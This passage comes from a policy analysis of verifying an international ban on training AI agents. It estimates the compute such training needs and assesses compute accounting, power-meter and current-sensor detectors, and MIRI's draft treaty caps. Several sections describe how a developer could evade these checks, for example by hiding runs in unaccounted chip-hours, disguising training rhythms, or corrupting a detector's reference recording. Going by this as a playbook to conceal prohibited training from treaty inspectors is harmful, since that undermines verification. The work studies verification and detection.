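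Training narrower agents takes even less compute. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agentic coding with a 32-billion-parameter model. Each run used 256 H100s for about 16 hours, or 4,096 GPU-hours, which cost about $8,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The experiment's six runs together used 24,576 GPU-hours, a sixth of R1's total. Two H100s could complete one run in 90 days if the model fitted on them.

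The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability may also fall over time. Epoch AI estimates a five- to tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability, but not of training one. If training compute fell equally fast, a programme that needed 57,000 chips in one year would need 6,000–11,000 in the next. But Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability. It also says that a model below some size probably can't be a strong general agent.

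This argument assumes that fleets will keep growing faster than training runs, which is uncertain beyond the next year or two. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the leading developers' compute has grown faster, partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production. Their training runs would have to grow more slowly too, so the share of a developer's fleet that a frontier run takes might stay about the same.

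### A leading agent or a useful one

Much of the disagreement arises because the two arguments are about different programmes. The first concerns a developer that wants an agent as good as the best, while the second is strongest for a developer that would settle for less. If a rule is meant to stop one company secretly gaining a lead over the others, inspectors would have to find programmes that use several per cent of the fleet. If it bars training any capable autonomous agent, they would have to find programmes that use well under 0.1%.

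MiMo-V2.6-Pro makes it harder to defend the first argument with this distinction, because an agent from a small run already comes close to the leading agents on some tests. The gap is larger on harder tests, so the final gains may still take a lot of compute. Settling the question would require knowing how much reinforcement learning went into the leading agents.

Developers have not disclosed how much reinforcement-learning compute they used for the leading models of 2026, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used for the large run it restarted in August. If Astra's training lasted 90 days and reinforcement learning took half of it, reinforcement learning used about 270 million H100e-hours, more than twice the Grok 4 figure. If its share was 5%, it used about 27 million, less than a quarter of the Grok 4 figure.

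## Whether inspectors could find such a programme

If inspectors could account for 99% of OpenAI's chip-hours, they would have a good chance of noticing an undeclared run as large as Grok 4's, which would occupy about 3.3% of the fleet for 90 days. The unaccounted-for 1% could hold almost thirty runs like Xiaomi's. If the rules allowed some reinforcement learning, inspectors could not tell from even a complete account of chip use whether a model was being trained to do mathematics or to act as an agent.

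### How compute accounting works

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four checks: that the declared work really happened, that the rules allowed it, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no unknown data centres. Compute accounting is a way to check that the known data centres did nothing else. It only works if inspectors can also confirm the declared work. Together with the description by Scher and Thiergart, their report gives roughly these steps:

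1. The developer declares its clusters and what they ran, including the code, the data and the models that came out.
2. Inspectors measure how much the chips did in total. They could use power meters, devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, or logs that the chips sign themselves.
3. Inspectors re-run random segments of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, and check that they get approximately the same results.
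4. Inspectors subtract the verified work from the total. The developer passes if the remainder is too small for a violation.

A small sample of re-runs can go a long way. If a share q of the declared segments is false and inspectors re-run k segments at random, their chance of picking at least one false segment is:

chance = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If 5% of segments are false, inspectors who re-run 90 segments have a 99% chance of catching at least one false one. They need about 15,000 re-runs for the same chance if only 0.03% are false. Both figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which is optimistic. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake the records of a computation it never did, so inspectors would need further tests.

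Reinforcement learning is probably harder to re-run than pre-training. The model chooses each token partly at random, and tiny differences in arithmetic between chips can change the text that follows. An agent's rollouts also depend on what its tools returned, so inspectors would presumably need records of those results and a working copy of each environment.

Scher and Thiergart expect most of the mechanisms they survey, including the trusted computers for re-running work, to need years of research and development.

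### Repeated arithmetic and slow jobs

The measured total can exceed the declared total without any violation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recalculates them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8, and steps repeated after crashes add more. A developer using the standard formula could therefore honestly declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

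The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4.7 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, more than three times what Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning. Inspectors have to determine whether this extra compute went to repeated arithmetic or to another job. The developer's code should show how much arithmetic is repeated, and re-running a segment of the training shows how many operations the hardware carries out. Inspectors who can make both checks could resolve most of the uncertainty.

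Counting GPU-hours instead of FLOP avoids the problem, but inspectors then need to know how many hours a job should have taken. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow. This requires estimating the best utilisation a job could reach, which they list as an open research problem.

Reinforcement learning makes that estimate especially uncertain, because plausible utilisation ranges from about 1% to 20%. Suppose a developer declares 10 million GPU-hours of permitted reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, when better software would have reached 10% and needed only half the hours. Inspectors then have to decide whether the other 5 million GPU-hours were wasted or used for something else. Waste on this scale is quite believable, since ROLL Flash reports that better scheduling alone cut training time on household tasks by more than a third.

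### What a 5% remainder could hold

Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of OpenAI's fleet, at its estimated size at the end of 2025. Over 90 days, the remainder is:

1,743,000 H100e × 5% × 90 × 24 hours ≈ 188 million H100e-hours

This is one and a half times the estimate for Grok 4's reinforcement learning. The 5% is an assumption, so the table also gives smaller remainders.

| Share unaccounted for | H100e-hours in 90 days | What would fit |
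|---|---|---|
| 5% | 188 million | Grok 4's reinforcement learning, 1.5 times |
| 1% | 38 million | MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning, 29 times |
| 0.1% | 3.8 million | MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning, 2.9 times |
| 0.01% | 0.38 million | All the training that led from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, 2.6 times |

Counting experiments as well as the final run makes a programme easier to find, but inspectors who leave 5% of the compute unaccounted for could still miss it. Over a year, that 5% is 763 million H100e-hours. The Grok 4 case would fit within it if the whole programme used four times the compute of the final run (492 million), but not if it used ten times (1.23 billion).

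Watching for longer helps with random errors in the daily accounts, because they partly cancel out over several months. But a consistent error, such as always allowing too many hours for a certain kind of job, grows along with the total.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for large-scale activities, which they define as those using thousands of chips for several months. Xiaomi's run probably used enough chips, but it lasted only about five days.

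### The post-training cap in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a draft treaty with limits that would require far more precise accounts. The treaty would prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

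The post-training cap mainly targets models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Many of these have open weights, and governments can't stop people from using them, but the team thinks governments could still prevent large modifications to them. The draft's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether the compute for generating rollouts counts.

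The same method as before converts the cap into GPU-hours. The 8-bit arithmetic row uses the draft's example, in which 16 H100s at 50% utilisation take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. The other rows use 16-bit arithmetic.

| Utilisation | H100-hours for 10²³ FLOP | Chips occupied for 90 days | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 8-bit | 28,000 | 13 | 0.0007% |
| 30% | 94,000 | 43 | 0.002% |
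| 10% | 281,000 | 130 | 0.007% |
| 1% | 2.8 million | 1,300 | 0.07% |

Inspectors would need accounts of OpenAI's chip use accurate to between one part in 1,300 and one part in 130,000 to enforce the cap by accounting alone. The bottom row may be the most realistic for reinforcement learning, since both R1-Zero and MiMo-V2.6-Pro seem to have run at around 1% utilisation. Even in that case, a 5% remainder would be about 67 times too large.

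Some of the runs discussed so far would also fall under the cap. R1-Zero used perhaps 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the monitoring threshold. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning used nearly 8 × 10²² FLOP by the fullest count, so it would have needed approval but stayed under the cap. Mid-training could push the total over the cap, because the draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training. For a model of Pro's size, about 400 billion tokens of mid-training would reach 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about 440 times as much compute as the cap allows, by the estimates given earlier.

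Scher and colleagues don't expect inspectors to find such small runs by subtraction in a busy research fleet. The agreement they propose would stop most frontier training and research, so most of the remaining work would be inference on existing models. Inspectors would have continuous access to the data centres and could limit the speed of connections between chips, which matters more for training than for inference. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors still couldn't verify. These conditions make the accounting easier, but they are much stricter than a rule that lets a developer keep training everything except agents.

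Inspectors would also have to find chips outside the declared data centres. The team thinks inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The Grok 4 case, a programme using 57,000 chips for 90 days, would be hard to move to a secret site. It is much less clear whether the 600 chips that could repeat Xiaomi's run in the same time would be hard to hide.

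### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Power meters are an attractive way to measure total chip use because inspectors can install them without trusting the developer's chips or software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss.

Every operation takes energy, so total energy limits total work. But the energy per operation depends on things like the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, and a meter outside the chip can't separate these. The energy part of the calculation is:

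β = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔE ÷ (r_hidden × C)

Here C is the number of operations the chips could do at their peak rate, and β is the hidden work as a share of C. Declared work fills a share h of that capacity, and each of its operations takes between r_low and r_high joules. A hidden operation takes at least r_hidden joules, and ΔE is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than arithmetic. For example, if declared work fills half the capacity and the gap between r_high and r_low is a tenth of r_hidden, the first term is 5%. The hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so the team takes the lower of the two limits.

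With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter alone could not rule out more hidden operations than the chips' entire capacity for declared work. Hidden operations can exceed that capacity because chips process some number formats faster than others. This upper limit assumes the worst value for every unknown at once, but the team also found a way of running the chips that hid enough operations for a β of at least 0.41. With the tightest restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, β fell to 0.059.

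The 5.9% is a share of peak arithmetic, and real jobs run well below the peak, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% in the example above. On OpenAI's fleet, 5.9% of peak arithmetic over 90 days would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 18 times the estimate for Grok 4's reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation. The A100 result may not apply to newer chips or a mixed fleet, but it suggests that total energy is far too coarse a measure for finding even the largest disclosed run.

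### Detecting training from power and current

Changes in power use over time are more informative than the total. When many chips train in step, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector that follows this cycle as it speeds up and slows down (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

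The detector was tested on simulated data because companies keep measurements from whole facilities private. In each simulation, one large job had 90% of the peak power allotted to AI work, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it varied moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

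The team also tested ways to evade the detector. The most effective one hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Observing for longer also reduces false alarms, because a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day for every meter.

In a small training experiment, training with this form of evasion also took 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for a large reinforcement-learning run, the Grok 4 case would grow from 3.3% to 6.3% of OpenAI's chips for 90 days and would no longer fit into a 5% remainder.

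Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector on real hardware, though on only one chip. A sensor clamped to the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, ran inference on it, did other calculations or sat idle. The detector learned the current patterns of the declared work, inference and idling, without needing examples of prohibited training, and flagged anything different.

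The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including under the five kinds of evasion that Kimpson tested. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in one day's recordings, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The result depends on an honest reference recording of the declared work. When the recording left out idling, the detector raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed a problem. But the detector could miss hidden training, and raise no alarm on declared work, if the recording contained training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the detector with known training. These checks may not be enough, because one corrupted detector still flagged ordinary training but missed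 a hidden run.

Inspectors wouldn't need a sensor on every chip if they could choose chips at random. The formula for sampling declared segments also applies here, with q as the share of chips the programme occupies. To have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the programme's chips, they would need about 140 sensors in the Grok 4 case. For Xiaomi's run, they would need about 800 if it used 10,000 chips at once, or 13,000 if it used 600 chips for 90 days. If each sensor produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 13,000 sensors would produce nearly 1,500 an hour. These numbers are extrapolated from one chip and a small model, but they suggest that false alarms could limit the search for small programmes more than the number of sensors would.

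### Whether the results carry over to reinforcement learning

Neither experiment included reinforcement learning. The simulation covered synchronous training, fine-tuning and inference, and the only training Kimpson recorded was two kinds of fine-tuning. Any conclusion about reinforcement learning is therefore an inference from how the detectors work.

Rollouts are inference, so a detector that looks for the repeating cycles of training would probably miss them. It would have to detect the parameter updates, which usually make up less than half of an agent run. Updates are too infrequent for the power detector, which looks for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds. R1-Zero averaged one update every 69 seconds and MiMo-V2.6-Pro about one every four hours. But the chips may process many smaller batches within each update, which could produce faster cycles that the power detector can detect while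 the update lasts.

Asynchronous training, as with Grok 4.5, adds another complication because rollouts and updates run at the same time. A meter for a whole building would record the two mixed together, while a meter on only the chips running updates might record a more regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues make no claim about training without synchronised steps.

Kimpson's method may carry over better to reinforcement learning, because it flags any departure from declared work rather than relying on one rhythm. It would probably flag the updates. But rollouts might look the same as serving customers, especially if the developer used the same model and software for both. To detect the programme, a sensor would then have to be on a chip that does updates. If only half the programme's chips did updates, inspectors would need about twice as many sensors.

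A bigger obstacle is that frontier developers do a lot of permitted training. In both experiments the declared work was mostly or entirely inference, whereas OpenAI spent about half its compute budget on R&D in 2025. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that permitted training would also trigger their power detector. To identify which run produced a signal and how large it was, inspectors would need the total-energy measurements that proved imprecise. With the current sensor, inspectors would have to add permitted training to the reference recording, and the detector might then accept prohibited training that resembled it.

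Both methods therefore seem better suited to a data centre where the rules allow only inference. If a developer agreed to keep all its training in certain buildings, inspectors could use the detectors in the others and reserve the more intrusive checks for the training sites.

### Why compute does not show what a model is learning

Suppose a rule allows reinforcement learning for mathematics but prohibits it for agents. Both kinds of training can use the same base model, algorithm and chips. Agent rollouts usually involve more reading and more waiting for tools, which may affect power use and utilisation, but a model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter also reads results and waits for tools. One run can also mix both kinds of task, and inspectors couldn't work out the proportions from its total compute.

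The differences are in the tasks, tools, environments and what the grader rewards, so inspectors would have to examine those directly. Baker and colleagues treat this check as separate from compute accounting. The developer would provide its models, data and code to a secure cluster, where inspectors could run agreed tests and learn little more than the results. Re-running parts of the training would help confirm that the model had trained on the tasks the developer declared.

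The rule also has to define agent training precisely enough for inspectors to test whether a training run qualifies. The definition could refer to the number of turns, the tools available or the kind of task, but a mathematics problem that takes twenty rounds of writing and running code might or might not count. Baker and colleagues leave writing such rules to other research and say it poses significant challenges.

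Testing the finished model would help, but a good score on agent tasks doesn't prove that the developer trained it on them. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was somewhat better than V3 at fixing software bugs, despite very little reinforcement learning on such work. Inspectors would need to know how much improvement to expect from permitted training before they could treat a higher score as suspicious.

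Scher and colleagues' draft would give inspectors much of the missing evidence about declared runs above 10²² FLOP. Developers would have to submit all their training code and data in advance, and inspectors could examine the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities were worrying. The draft also restricts these runs to a list of approved techniques, but that list alone would not distinguish mathematics training from agent training, because the same reinforcement-learning algorithm works for both.

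If a run is undeclared, inspectors have no task list to examine. They may have only unexplained GPU-hours or an alarm. An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the work was undeclared, because non-AI calculations also set it off. The inspectors' next step would be to demand an explanation and the records from the chips involved.

People inside the company might also know what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work among their six layers of verification. The first two need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the developer. Building environments for agents can take a lot of staff, which should add possible witnesses, but automation may reduce the staff needed. Cursor, for example, had agents build environments for Grok 4.5.
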